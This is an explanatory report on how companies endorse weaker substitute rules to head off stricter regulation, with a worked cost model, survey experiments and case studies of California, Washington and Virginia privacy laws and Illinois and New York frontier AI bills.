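# Industry endorsement of weaker substitute rules in technology regulation

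## What it means to endorse a weaker rule in place of a stricter one

A technology company facing a strict bill can oppose it or endorse a more lenient one on the same subject. If the lenient bill passes, legislators may consider the issue settled and drop the stricter one. In April 2026, OpenAI was backing one Illinois bill on advanced AI. By mid-May it had endorsed a stricter rival, as Miller reported in *It's just a bill* (2026).

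A substitute rule is a weaker rule whose passage makes a stricter rule on the same matter less likely, whether or not anyone intends that effect. A company engages in substitution when it endorses a weaker rule in order to displace a stricter one. Saying that a company has done this is a claim about its motive, so it needs evidence beyond the endorsement. A company genuinely supports a rule if it would still want that rule with no stricter one in prospect.

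An endorsement alone doesn't show whether a company wants a weak rule for its own sake or only to avoid a strict one. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: no rule (N), a weak rule (W) and a strict rule (S). From best to worst, Company A ranks them W, N, S, and Company B ranks them N, W, S. While S looks unlikely, A asks for W and B opposes it. Once S looks likely, both have reason to endorse W, and they may do so in the same words, even though B would oppose W again if the threat of S went away. The two motives can also overlap. Company A dislikes S too, so it may want W for its own sake and push harder for it because W will prevent S.

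Political scientists use the term "problem of preferences" for the difficulty of telling whether a group that endorses a policy wants it or is trying to avoid something worse. In 1965, a few months before Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance for the elderly, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could strongly support a major part of the plan. Read alone, the letter suggests that manufacturers favoured Medicare. In *The “Problem of Preferences”*, Broockman (2012) examined a wider range of evidence, including the papers of the main business lobbies, minutes of closed committee sessions and President Johnson's telephone conversations. He concluded that key business groups never favoured the programme, and that they promoted narrower alternatives once its passage looked likely. Peter Swenson, one of the scholars Broockman was answering,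 argues that large employers often did want welfare programmes, because the state would take over a cost that their smaller competitors did not bear. He points out that businesses also voiced support in private.

Observers can also misread a company's silence. For *Breaking ranks* (2025), Drahos conducted 71 confidential interviews about federal methane rules for the US oil and gas industry. Under President Obama, a few companies favoured regulation but did not say so publicly, partly because they did not want to lose standing with their peers. Drahos distinguishes a firm's genuine preference from the position it takes, and uses the term "strategic support" for cases where a firm backs a rule it does not want. This category is broader than substitution, because a firm might back a rule it dislikes only because the rule is coming anyway and the firm wants a say in it.

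The claim that a weak rule displaced a stricter one needs evidence, as does any claim about the industry's motive for endorsing it. If the strict bill never had the votes to pass, the weak one displaced nothing, and the state gained a weak law. A weak rule can even make a strict one more likely. One oil executive told Drahos that the methane rule for new facilities was "the camel's nose under the tent", since it would oblige the government to regulate the much larger number of existing ones.

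### Open opposition, self-regulation and capture

In May 2026, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, openly opposed the stricter Illinois bill, testifying that its audit requirement was "critically flawed" (NetChoice, 2026). Substitution is harder to recognize as opposition because the company endorses a rule, though a weaker one. It comes closest to what Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, calls hedging. Meckling sorts business strategies by whether a rule would help or hurt the firm and how much regulatory pressure the firm perceives. Hedging makes sense for a firm that expects regulation to come and expects to lose from it.

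A company's own endorsement is only part of its position, because it can oppose the same rule at the same time through trade associations and coalitions. In *Laboratories of Capture*, a study of state privacy laws for the advocacy group Issue One, Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland write that technology firms rarely testify under their own names and leave testimony to these groups.

Self-regulation means that companies write and police their own rules. They may do so for reasons unrelated to any bill. Drahos notes that firms in an industry share a reputation, and that some set up common standards to protect it from the industry's worst firms. Self-regulation is relevant to substitution only when a company offers it as a reason not to legislate.

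Regulatory capture is a broader charge than substitution, because it means that a public body has come to serve the industry it should be regulating, across many decisions and often for years. Zeng and colleagues extend the term to legislatures that let lobbyists draft their privacy bills. Substitution concerns a single matter and can succeed in a legislature that nobody has captured. It requires some legislative independence, because where industry already controls the outcome, a strict bill has no chance and a company has no need to endorse a weaker one.

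### How a state bill becomes law

Congress has passed no comprehensive privacy law, and the states have filled much of the gap. The effect a company's endorsement can have therefore depends a good deal on how a bill moves through a state legislature.

California is typical. A legislator introduces the bill and it goes to a committee, which usually holds a hearing where anyone may testify for or against it. The committee can amend the text, and a majority of its members must approve it. Most bills never reach the floor, where the whole chamber votes; the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* says "only a fraction" do. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. Once it passes the chamber where it started, it goes through the same steps in the other. If the second chamber changes the text, the first has to agree. If they cannot agree, members of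 both may meet in a conference committee to write a joint version, and both chambers vote again. The Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law* describes this step for that state.

After both chambers of the California legislature pass a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The legislature can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The governor can therefore stop a bill that most legislators support, and a handful of committee members can stop one earlier, even if the full chamber would have passed it. A company that wants a different text has the most to gain from persuading the governor and those committee members.

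In New York, the governor may sign a bill on condition that the legislature later changes it. The change, called a chapter amendment, requires agreement between the governor, the Assembly and the Senate. According to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”*, it usually follows within a few months, and the group knows of none that was stopped or vetoed. The governor's signing memo usually outlines the change but sometimes omits the specifics, so the public may not learn what the law will require until the amending bill appears. Governor Kathy Hochul spent the last weeks of 2025 negotiating such changes while she worked through more than 100 bills, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). One of the bills she signed imposed safety protocols on AI developers.

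### Five routes by which a weak rule displaces a strict one

The most direct way to replace a stricter rule with a weaker one is to back a rival bill in the same session. Zeng and colleagues call this tactic "flooding the zone." In their account, once a strong privacy bill gains ground, several milder ones appear together. The extra bills take up the time of a small staff and divide advocates, and legislators settle on a mild text as the compromise. Zeng and colleagues are campaigning for stronger laws, and the pattern they describe also has a more ordinary explanation. When a subject becomes popular, many legislators want to sponsor their own bill on it.

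Amendments can also replace a stricter rule with a weaker one, without a second bill. In California, a "gut and amend" removes everything in a bill and puts different provisions in its place, a definition that Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Gut-and-Amend Bills*, takes from the state's Office of Legislative Counsel. New York legislators can amend a bill at any time and as often as they like, and each new version keeps the old number with a letter after it (New York City Bar Association, *New York State Legislative Process*). Someone who endorsed the first version may find their name attached to a later, rather different one. Most weakening is less drastic, such as narrowing a definition or turning a ban into a right to opt out. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI (the most capable general models), required independent audits. Negotiators removed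 the requirement, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes "heavy industry influence" on those talks.

A model bill is a draft text offered to legislators in many states. It gains authority each time a state enacts it, so the decisive vote sometimes happens in another state. Nineteen states passed comprehensive privacy laws between 2018 and 2024. According to Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, eighteen of those laws follow a single framework, which began as a Washington State bill that never passed there. Virginia enacted it first. Zeng and colleagues say model bills appeal to legislators because one aide may have hundreds of bills to analyse in a session, and a finished text saves a lot of work. They also report that an Amazon lobbyist drafted Virginia's version.

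It is less clear how much of the spread lobbying explains. Francis lists it as one possible factor, along with California's competing law, which was hard to copy because it kept changing. Zeng and colleagues point out that Francis's employer, the Future of Privacy Forum, takes money from technology companies. States can also strengthen a weak model, as Colorado and Connecticut did when they copied the framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement, though Illinois added an audit requirement. OpenAI has endorsed the common part as the basis of a de facto national standard, under the name "reverse federalism".

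A federal law can go further, because it can cancel strict state laws already in force as well as pending bills. Lawyers call it pre-emption when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. One ordinary reason companies want it is that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. Dominion Energy, which runs interstate gas pipelines, asked in 2019 for "a consistent and rigorous national standard" on methane, and Drahos sees the wish for uniformity as part of its motive. A national standard is a weaker substitute only if it is less rigorous than the state rules it replaces. Disagreement over pre-emption helped stop two federal privacy bills, one in 2022 and one in 2024.

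The remaining route involves no law. A company or trade group announces a voluntary programme, and legislators conclude that they can leave the problem alone. The programme is not strictly a substitute rule, since nobody passes it, but it can remove the demand for one. NetChoice (2026) made this argument in Illinois in May 2026, when it faulted a bill on AI and young users for not building on "existing private sector solutions". NetChoice was openly opposing the bill, so the example illustrates the argument but does not show it succeeding.

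### Where the strength of a bill lies

Two bills can have the same title and stated purpose but require very different things of a company. The differences are usually in a few parts of the bills.

A rule can be weaker because it applies to fewer companies. Most of Florida's privacy law applies only to companies that have over $1 billion in global revenue and meet one of three further tests, such as running an app store with at least 250,000 applications. Narrow coverage does not always make a rule weak, however. The Illinois frontier AI law places most of its duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have $500 million in annual revenue, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These thresholds spare small companies most of these duties but still cover the developers of the most capable systems.

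Rules can also differ in their defaults. Under an opt-in rule, a company needs a person's consent before it acts, while under an opt-out rule it may act until the person objects. Few people change a default, so the choice between the two can decide how much data a company ends up with. The privacy framework that Virginia adopted is stricter than California's on this point, though it is considered weaker overall. It generally requires opt-in consent for sensitive data such as health conditions or religious beliefs, whereas California only lets people limit how a business uses such data. Judging whether one bill is weaker than another therefore requires comparing them part by part.

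A bill may require a company only to disclose what it does, or it may also require something stricter, such as an audit. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York does. An auditor checks whether a company has kept its promises, while disclosure alone only lets outsiders know what those promises are.

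In the states that follow the Washington framework, only the attorney general can enforce the privacy law, and that office has many other laws to enforce. In California, the attorney general shares enforcement with a dedicated privacy agency. A private right of action lets injured people sue for themselves, so enforcement doesn't depend on one office's priorities. California grants this right only for data breaches, and the other eighteen states don't grant it at all. Disagreement over it was the main reason Washington never passed its own bill.

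A right to cure gives a company a period in which it can fix a violation and avoid a penalty. Eight states, including Virginia and Texas, require the attorney general to offer that chance every time, and the requirement has no end date. Supporters can fairly say that it gets problems fixed without a lawsuit, but it also means that a company risks little by waiting to fix a violation until someone notices it.

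A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, so its value to the public depends on how demanding those conditions are. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed first, would have shielded developers from liability even for a disaster that killed 100 people, if they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026).

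The clause that sets a federal law as a floor or a ceiling can matter more than the rest of the bill. States may add stricter rules to a floor but not to a ceiling. Environmental law has many floors. In May 2026, for example, the Illinois Senate passed a bill that reaffirms the state's authority to protect its air and water beyond the federal minimum. Even a modest federal law overrides every stricter state law if it sets a ceiling, while the same law written as a floor leaves them in force.

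## Why a company would back a rule: models and experiments

### A worked example

Whether a company gains by backing a weaker rule depends largely on how likely the stricter one is to pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict rule would cost a firm C = 100 and give the public a benefit of B = 100. A weak rule on the same matter would cost the firm c = 30 and give the public b = 40. Without a substitute, the strict rule passes with probability q. If the firm backs the weak rule, it is certain to pass and the strict rule cannot.

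Suppose a strong rule would cost a firm C = 100 and benefit the public by B = 100, and would pass with probability q if the firm did nothing. If the firm backs a weak rule, that rule passes instead, costing the firm c = 30 and benefiting the public by b = 40. The firm's expected cost is 100q if it does nothing and 30 if it backs the weak rule, so it gains by backing the weak rule when q exceeds c/C = 0.3. The public's expected benefit is 100q without the weak rule and 40 with it, so the public loses when q exceeds b/B = 0.4.

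When q is 0.2, the firm opposes the weak rule, even though the public would be better off with it. When q is 0.6, the firm saves 30 by endorsing the rule, but the public loses 20. A strategic endorsement can still be a good bargain for the public. When q is 0.35, both gain 5, so legislators should accept the deal even though the firm is acting strategically and would withdraw its support if the strict bill collapsed.

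Both sides can gain in this example only because the weak rule is good value. It delivers 40 for a cost of 30, while the strict rule delivers 100 for 100. If the weak rule were worth only 20 to the public, the public's threshold would fall to 0.2, below the firm's. A firm guided by its costs alone would then back the weak rule only when the public would lose from it. A reporting duty that produces expensive paperwork nobody reads might be an example.

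In practice nobody knows q, the strict bill's chance of passing. A firm that dislikes both rules but endorses the weak one probably puts that chance above 30%, or somewhat lower if it is especially afraid of a large loss. But it would give the same endorsement at 35% as at 90%, and the public gains from the deal in the first case and loses 50 in the second. Two advocates who agree about the company's motive can still disagree about the deal because they estimate the bill's chances differently.

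The answer also changes if legislators may return to the subject. Suppose the strict rule could still pass in a second round, and only the costs and benefits of the final rule count. Let s be the probability that the strict rule passes in the second round if the weak rule is already in force, and t the probability that it passes if the first round produced no rule.

| Later chance with the weak rule in force (s) | Later chance with no rule in force (t) | Firm gains when q exceeds | Public loses when q exceeds |
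| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

If the chance of strengthening the law later is the same with or without the weak rule, the thresholds don't change. If the weak rule makes strengthening easier, as the oil executive who talked about the camel's nose feared, the firm backs it only at higher values of q, and the public can safely accept it at higher values too. If the weak rule makes strengthening harder, the firm wants it even when the strict bill is unlikely to pass, and the public should refuse the deal that looked good at 0.35. A federal ceiling has this effect on state legislatures. A clause that ends the weak rule after a few years would probably have the opposite effect, because it forces legislators to revisit the issue.

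### Voluntary restraint in the Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model

Economists have studied a related choice, in which firms restrain themselves before anyone passes a rule. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a three-stage game about pollution. In the first stage, identical firms make a binding decision about how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see these cuts and choose whether to organize and lobby. If they do, both sides spend money on influence, and the government may require further cuts. In the last stage, the firms compete in the market with the resulting pollution controls in place.

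Voluntary cuts alter the political fight before it starts. Consumers have less to gain from further cuts, so they lobby less. Firms find each further cut more expensive, so they resist harder. What makes it possible to head off regulation, though, is that lobbying is costly. Suppose a campaign would win consumers cleaner air that they value at 100 but would cost them 30 to run. A voluntary cut worth a little over 70 would be enough to keep them at home. (This is only approximate, since the voluntary cut also changes what the campaign would win.)

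How much firms do voluntarily depends on how hard it is for consumers to organize. If it is very hard, consumers don't organize and firms do nothing. If it is easier, firms cut just enough to keep consumers from organizing, and they have to cut more as organizing gets easier still. If it becomes easy enough, satisfying consumers may cost more than fighting them, and firms may stop trying. Each firm would also like the others to make the cuts, so firms can head off regulation over a wider range of conditions when they coordinate, for example through a trade association.

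Maxwell and colleagues show that when firms prevent regulation by cutting pollution voluntarily, both firms and consumers are better off than they would have been after a political fight. This holds even though lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and self-regulation can leave pollution even further from that ideal. Each unit of voluntary abatement reduces the mandatory abatement that lobbying would win by less than one unit, so consumers who chose to fight would end up with cleaner air than if the firms had done nothing. If consumers still choose not to fight, they must prefer what they already have. The result holds only if one side's spending has little effect on how well the other side's spending works.

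This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to substitute rules. It depends on consumers remaining free to push for stricter rules, and Maxwell and colleagues accept that consumers could lose if self-regulation weakened their threat to do so. A weak statute can weaken that threat a great deal, because legislators may refuse to reopen the subject or a federal ceiling may stop states from passing stricter rules. The model also assumes that voluntary cuts are irreversible, but a promise is worth less if the company can drop it once the strict bill has failed.

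Maxwell and colleagues also looked at data on US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no rule then limited them. To see whether the threat of regulation contributed to the fall, they compared states by the share of residents who belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after adjusting for income, population, geography and the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. States with many environmentalists could still differ in other ways, such as the views of factory managers. The data suggest that a threat of regulation leads firms to restrain themselves, but they can't show the other half of the theory, that restraint leads anyone to give up on regulation.

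### Experiments on voluntary programmes

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used survey experiments to test whether a voluntary programme by companies changes how voters, activists and government officials view a proposed federal rule. Respondents gave their view of the rule before and after reading about the programme.

The questions covered six environmental issues, and the programmes varied in depth and breadth. Companies promised more in a deep programme than in a shallow one. A broad programme included every company in the industry, and a narrow one included half. For bluefin tuna, the proposed rule was a ban on sales in the United States. Fishing companies agreed to stay out of 40% of the waters where the tuna live in the deep programme and 20% in the shallow one. For cars, the proposed rule was a minimum of 60 miles per gallon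 by 2020, and the voluntary minimums were 50 in the deep programme and 40 in the shallow one. The shallow minimum was close to the average that federal standards already required for that year.

The activists were either supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, or people who had signed an online climate petition. The officials worked in federal, state and local government. The article's supplement, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), breaks the results down by whether an issue came first, second or third in the survey. The table gives the range across those positions. Each figure is a change in support for the rule, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

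| Group | All companies, deep | All companies, shallow | Half of companies, deep | Half of companies, shallow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,374 Audubon supporters | −21 to −20 | −16 to −13 | −3 to −2 | −3 to −1 |
| 1,722 petition signers | −19 to −17 | −13 to −10 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| 923 officials | −12 to −11 | −10 to −7 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

The number of companies that joined a programme mattered much more than how ambitious it was. A shallow programme that every company joined reduced support by 7 to 16 points, while a deep programme that half of them joined barely changed it. Activists still reacted more to deep programmes than to shallow ones when all companies took part. Among 1,708 members of the public, broad programmes also had the larger effect, but these respondents reacted no differently to deep and shallow ones.

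A second experiment, on 608 other officials, tested more levels of participation. When half of the companies joined, support for regulation fell by 1 to 4 points, depending on where the issue appeared in the survey. At 95% participation it fell by 7 to 11 points, and at full participation by 12 to 16. A few holdouts therefore removed a substantial part of the political benefit, which gives companies a reason to get the whole industry to join.

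The small effect of narrow programmes is partly due to the study's design. Each respondent considered both a broad and a narrow version, and a programme that covers half an industry looks worse just after one that covers all of it. When Malhotra and colleagues analysed only responses to the first programme each person saw on the first issue, narrow programmes reduced support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters and by 4 among officials. Broad programmes still reduced it by about twice as much or more.

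The programmes were hypothetical, and participants heard no counterarguments. In a real campaign, an advocate would point out that 40 miles per gallon is close to existing law. Only about 9% of the officials invited to the first experiment completed it, and three quarters of those worked in local government, where they have no vote on federal rules. But the effects were similar across levels of government, and a separate test in 2018 found that asking people for their opinion beforehand did not distort the results.

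Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that corporate action can increase public support for legislation, although the effect depended on a person's political orientation. They ran two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and asked whether people want a law more or less after companies announce that they are adopting the practice. People might think the problem is under control, or they might realize for the first time that it needs regulation.

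Much of the disagreement may come from the different questions the researchers asked. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring a practice that companies had already adopted. If large companies already sell only cage-free eggs, a law requiring them looks affordable and has fewer opponents. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the proposed rule went far beyond the voluntary programme. Their design is closer to substitution, where a company offers less than the rule it wants to avoid.

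Both teams tested voluntary action, though, not the endorsement of a bill. An endorsement could have a larger effect, because a weak law binds every company it covers and full participation had the greatest effect on respondents. Or the effect could be smaller, because an endorsement by itself doesn't change how a company behaves, and legislators who hear one usually hear from the bill's critics as well.

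### What a firm wants and what it supports

The firm in the worked example would prefer no rule, and it supports the weak one only at some values of q. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson described the same behavior in the New Deal. They argued that employers who went along with the Social Security Act of 1935 were making the best of a weak position, and Broockman later argued much the same about Medicare.

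But c is negative if a rule brings a firm more than it costs. The firm will then want the rule even when q is zero, so its support is genuine. This could happen because the rule hurts competitors more, replaces many different rules with one, or limits liability, or because the people who run the firm agree with the rule's aim.

The competitive motive has the best evidence. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), models two firms that first make campaign contributions to influence a regulation and then compete for customers. The regulation raises both firms' costs, but it can raise one firm's costs much less than the other's. If the gap is large enough, the less affected firm gains more from its rival's higher costs than it loses by complying, so it lobbies for the rule.

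In 2009, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Alcoa, a large aluminium producer, was one of the bill's most vocal supporters, while its competitor Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a utility that burned mostly coal. The House modelled its bill on a draft published by a coalition that included Alcoa. Under Kennard's account, a company can help write a bill because it wants the bill to pass.

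Across a larger set of companies, Kennard found that firms were more likely to lobby for the 2009 bill if their competitors expected high costs from it. This is better evidence of motive than a finding about firms' own costs would be. A firm with low costs might accept a bill early just to avoid something worse, since its c/C is small. A firm with only that motive would seem to have less reason to care how the bill affected its competitors.

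A firm may not know at first whether a rule will help it. Colorado voters approved a renewable energy standard in 2004 over the opposition of Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility. Xcel then found that the standard burdened its competitors' older gas plants far more than its own, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter one. In the terms of the worked example, the first rule made strengthening easier because a powerful opponent learned from it that its estimate of c was wrong. The case also shows that a firm with a competitive advantage may want the stricter rule. A competitive motive can explain why a firm would prefer the weaker of two bills only if the weaker one hurts its rivals more.

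Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, argue that large firms can gain even when compliance costs every firm the same. A fixed cost, such as a legal department or a testing laboratory, takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. Some small firms leave the market, and the remaining firms gain their customers. In the model, neither large nor small firms have a reason to lobby for a rule that raises only the cost of each unit sold.

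To test this, Macedoni and Weinberger read over 3,000 US lobbying reports and used them to train a classifier with ChatGPT, which sorted over 30,000 reports by whether the firm supported or opposed stricter regulation. Larger firms were more likely to support it, especially in concentrated industries. Firms with heavy debts or a lot of fixed capital tended to oppose it, perhaps because they find it harder to adapt. But lobbying reports rarely give the reason for a firm's position. A large firm that backed a rule for fear of a worse one would count as a supporter, so much of the support from large firms could be substitution. The model also applies less well where a law exempts small firms, as the frontier AI laws do for most of their duties, because those firms then don't have to pay the fixed cost.

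c can also be negative when a company wants a single rule. If it already spends 50 on complying with different state laws, a federal law that replaces them all and costs 30 to comply with saves it 20. This motive is plausible for many firms, but multinationals don't always want uniformity. Kennard argues that they can gain when countries regulate differently, because a domestic rule raises the price of parts for competitors who buy at home. A firm that wants only uniformity should be willing to accept a strict national standard.

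Limiting liability can also make a company want a bill. Suppose a bill requires a company to publish a safety plan at a cost of 30 and protects it from lawsuits that it expects to cost 50. The company would prefer that bill to no bill at all. SB 3444 in Illinois offered this kind of exchange, though outsiders can't easily estimate how much such protection is worth to a company. The company's support for such a bill is genuine, but the bill may still be bad for the public, which gives up the right to compensation in exchange for a published safety plan.

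Finally, the people who run a company may agree with a rule's purpose. This is hard to establish from public statements. ExxonMobil wrote in its 2022 climate lobbying report that its direct lobbying was aligned with keeping warming well below 2 degrees Celsius, and Macedoni and Weinberger found that the company favoured stricter regulation in every case where they could determine its position. They also note that the company stands to gain if smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Statements a company has no reason to make are more informative, such as the private support for methane rules that Drahos found among a few oil and gas companies.

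## State privacy laws: from California's ballot measure to the Virginia model

### California's ballot measure and AB 375

In California, citizens can write a law and put it to a statewide vote if they collect enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, used this route for a privacy law. He told a US Senate committee, in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019), that the legislature was unlikely to pass one because of the influence of giant companies.

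His measure would have let people find out what information a company had collected about them and tell the company not to sell or share it. It would also have made companies more liable for data breaches. Mactaggart needed 366,000 signatures and collected 629,000. Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, AT&T and five other companies sat on the committee that opposed him, according to slides Mactaggart (2019) later showed to California senators.

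Mactaggart could withdraw the measure until 28 June 2018. About a week before that deadline, legislators revived a dead bill, AB 375, and rewrote it as an alternative, according to BakerHostetler's *California Legislative Effort to Avert Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018). Both chambers passed it on 28 June with no votes against. Governor Jerry Brown signed it less than two hours after it cleared the Assembly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018). Mactaggart withdrew his measure, and AB 375 became the California Consumer Privacy Act, the first comprehensive state privacy law.

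The main thing the statute gave up was part of the right to sue. Mactaggart acknowledged that it "lessened" this right, and what remained covers only data breaches. In other places the statute went further than the measure. Brennan, Woo and Hall, in *California consumer privacy bill fast tracked to replace November ballot initiative*, point out that it requires opt-in consent before a company sells the data of anyone under 16. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thought the bill might be weaker than the measure overall, but supported it as a real gain that only the threat of the measure had made possible. (Advocates would later try the same lever on chatbots for children.)

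Mactaggart said he preferred the certainty of a law to the uncertainty of an election. That choice is sensible if the law is nearly as good as the ballot measure. If, for example, AB 375 delivered 80% of what the measure would have, he should have taken the deal unless he thought his chance of winning in November was above 80%. Ten large companies were preparing to campaign against him.

Ease of amendment was probably an important advantage of the statute for the companies. Amending the ballot measure would have taken a 70% vote in both houses, while amending the statute took a simple majority, according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*, published during the final week. The statute didn't take effect until 2020, which left plenty of time to amend it.

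Outsiders can usually only guess how a company ranks its options, but Amazon's ranking is on record. For *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021), Reuters reviewed hundreds of the company's internal documents, including one from 2018 that discusses the California bill: "We strongly prefer no regulation, but if regulation becomes inevitable," the company would seek amendments to narrow it as far as possible. Company B in the first section has the same ranking, preferring no rule to a weak one and a weak one to a strict one. Amazon replied that Reuters had drawn incorrect conclusions from early, incomplete drafts. The document also covers only one company, and Amazon opposed the California law rather than endorsing it. A former employee told Reuters that people inside the company saw the law's passage as a major failure.

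Other businesses were more welcoming but then asked for changes. Less than six weeks after AB 375 passed, a business coalition wrote to Senator Bill Dodd, a co-author of the bill. In *Business Community Requests to Be Included in AB 375 Clean-Up Legislation* (2018), the coalition thanked him for getting the measure off the ballot and called the legislature "a better venue" for the subject. It asked him to postpone compliance until a year after the attorney general had finished writing regulations. It also wanted a narrower definition of personal information that excluded households, devices, and inferences about a person's preferences and behaviour.

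Some of these requests had good practical reasons. The coalition warned that an employee accused of sexual harassment might demand that the company delete the complaints, and that an abusive spouse might obtain data about the rest of the household. But inferences about people also account for much of their data's value to advertisers. The legislature passed a clean-up bill that August, and Mactaggart later said that the law had stayed substantially as agreed.

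He didn't trust the law to stay that way. A future legislature "could change all of it", he told Politico, and in 2020 he went back to the ballot with Proposition 24, which voters approved. It added protections for sensitive data such as precise location, gave people the right to correct information about them, and created an agency to enforce the law. It also barred the legislature from weakening the law, which removed the advantage the 2018 statute had given companies.

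AB 375 therefore did little to prevent a stricter rule later. In the worked example's terms, a second round was still possible because Mactaggart could propose another ballot measure, which Virginia's citizens cannot do.

### Washington: support that depended on the right to sue

Amazon and Microsoft both have their headquarters in Washington State, and both had helped shape its privacy laws. In 2015, state representative Jeff Morris introduced a bill to give people more control over biometric data such as fingerprints, face scans and voice recordings. Lobbyists for Amazon and other firms persuaded legislators to insert alternative language, often word for word. When the bill passed in 2017, Morris called it the first of its kind in the country. Amazon's policy team wrote internally that the law would have "little, if any, direct impact" on the company. According to Reuters, Amazon never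 took a public position on the bill and left public opposition to trade groups it helped fund.

The Washington Privacy Act followed in January 2019, and this time Microsoft supported the bill openly. Its president, Brad Smith, called legislators, its chief privacy officer testified in favour, and another executive, Ryan Harkins, marked up the final draft, crossing out sections he did not like. Zeng and colleagues report that Microsoft's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to over $1 million in 2019, though these totals cover all of its lobbying there, not just privacy. The attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but legislators left it out. The bill died in April.

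The industry's reaction to a 2021 amendment is the clearest evidence of what it wanted from the bill. In March of that year Samantha Kersul, a lobbyist for TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon, urged legislators to pass what she called the most "well-negotiated privacy bill in the country." Drew Hansen, a Democratic committee chair, then added a limited right to sue. By early April Kersul was asking legislators to reject the bill, warning of "opening the floodgates for class-action liabilities." Microsoft's representative testified for the bill in March but was absent in April, according to the journalist Eli Sanders, who followed both hearings. The Internet Association, to which Microsoft belonged, now strongly opposed the bill.

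Hansen's version would have let people seek a court order to stop a company's violation, but not punitive damages. So TechNet was willing to accept every duty in the bill, but not even a modest right to sue. The reversal shows how much its members' support depended on who could enforce the law, though not why they had backed the original bill.

Many privacy advocates also opposed the bill, both before and after the change. Bill Block of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) testified that the bill's budget would fully fund only one lawyer in the attorney general's office and assumed three investigations a year. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, however, supported Hansen's changes. The committee approved the amended bill 19 to 13, but it failed in the legislature for the third time, as The Register's *Big Tech loves talking up privacy* (2022) noted.

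### Virginia: a bill from an Amazon lobbyist

By then Virginia had already passed a law based on the Washington text. Senator David Marsden, the sponsor, told Reuters that Meade Spotts, a lobbyist on contract to Amazon, had given him the bill. Marsden had earlier helped pass another bill that Amazon drafted, which let small automated vehicles carry packages from delivery trucks to homes. He said Amazon was "surprised how easy that went" and came back to him.

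A 2014 Amazon document identifies Marsden as a priority under a programme called "watering the flowers", which aimed to create a "well-tended garden" of influential people who could help in a policy crisis. Amazon ranked officials by strategic importance and required staff to record every contact with them in a database. The highest-ranked officials were to receive a meeting, a site visit or a campaign donation at least once a year. In the first half of 2017, staff held 1,000 such meetings in North and South America.

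Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose tenfold, from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. Amazon had large interests in the state besides the privacy bill. It chose Virginia for its second headquarters, won $750 million in incentives from the legislature, and runs one of its largest clusters of data centres there. The donations probably helped it get lawmakers to listen on many subjects, so Marsden's own account of where the text came from is much better evidence of Amazon's part in the privacy law.

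Legislators introduced the bill on 20 January 2021, a Senate committee heard it a week later, and both chambers had passed it by 2 March. Zeng and colleagues count 17 lobbyists for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Richmond that session, up from 12 in the previous cycle. Amazon and Microsoft testified in favour. Marsden relied on Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum to answer technical questions. Amazon partly funded this research group and had recommended it to him. He told the committee that the group had "some corporate funding" but did not mention Amazon. Gray told Reuters that her organization works independently and that Amazon is one of more than 200 donors.

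Few people argued against the bill. In February, the digital rights group EFF asked Virginians to send in comments opposing it. Leonard Bennett, a lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center, said consumer advocates learned of the bill only shortly before it passed. When Ibraheem Samirah, one of the few legislators to oppose it, tried to raise concerns at a hearing, the committee chair, who was also a sponsor, cut him off.

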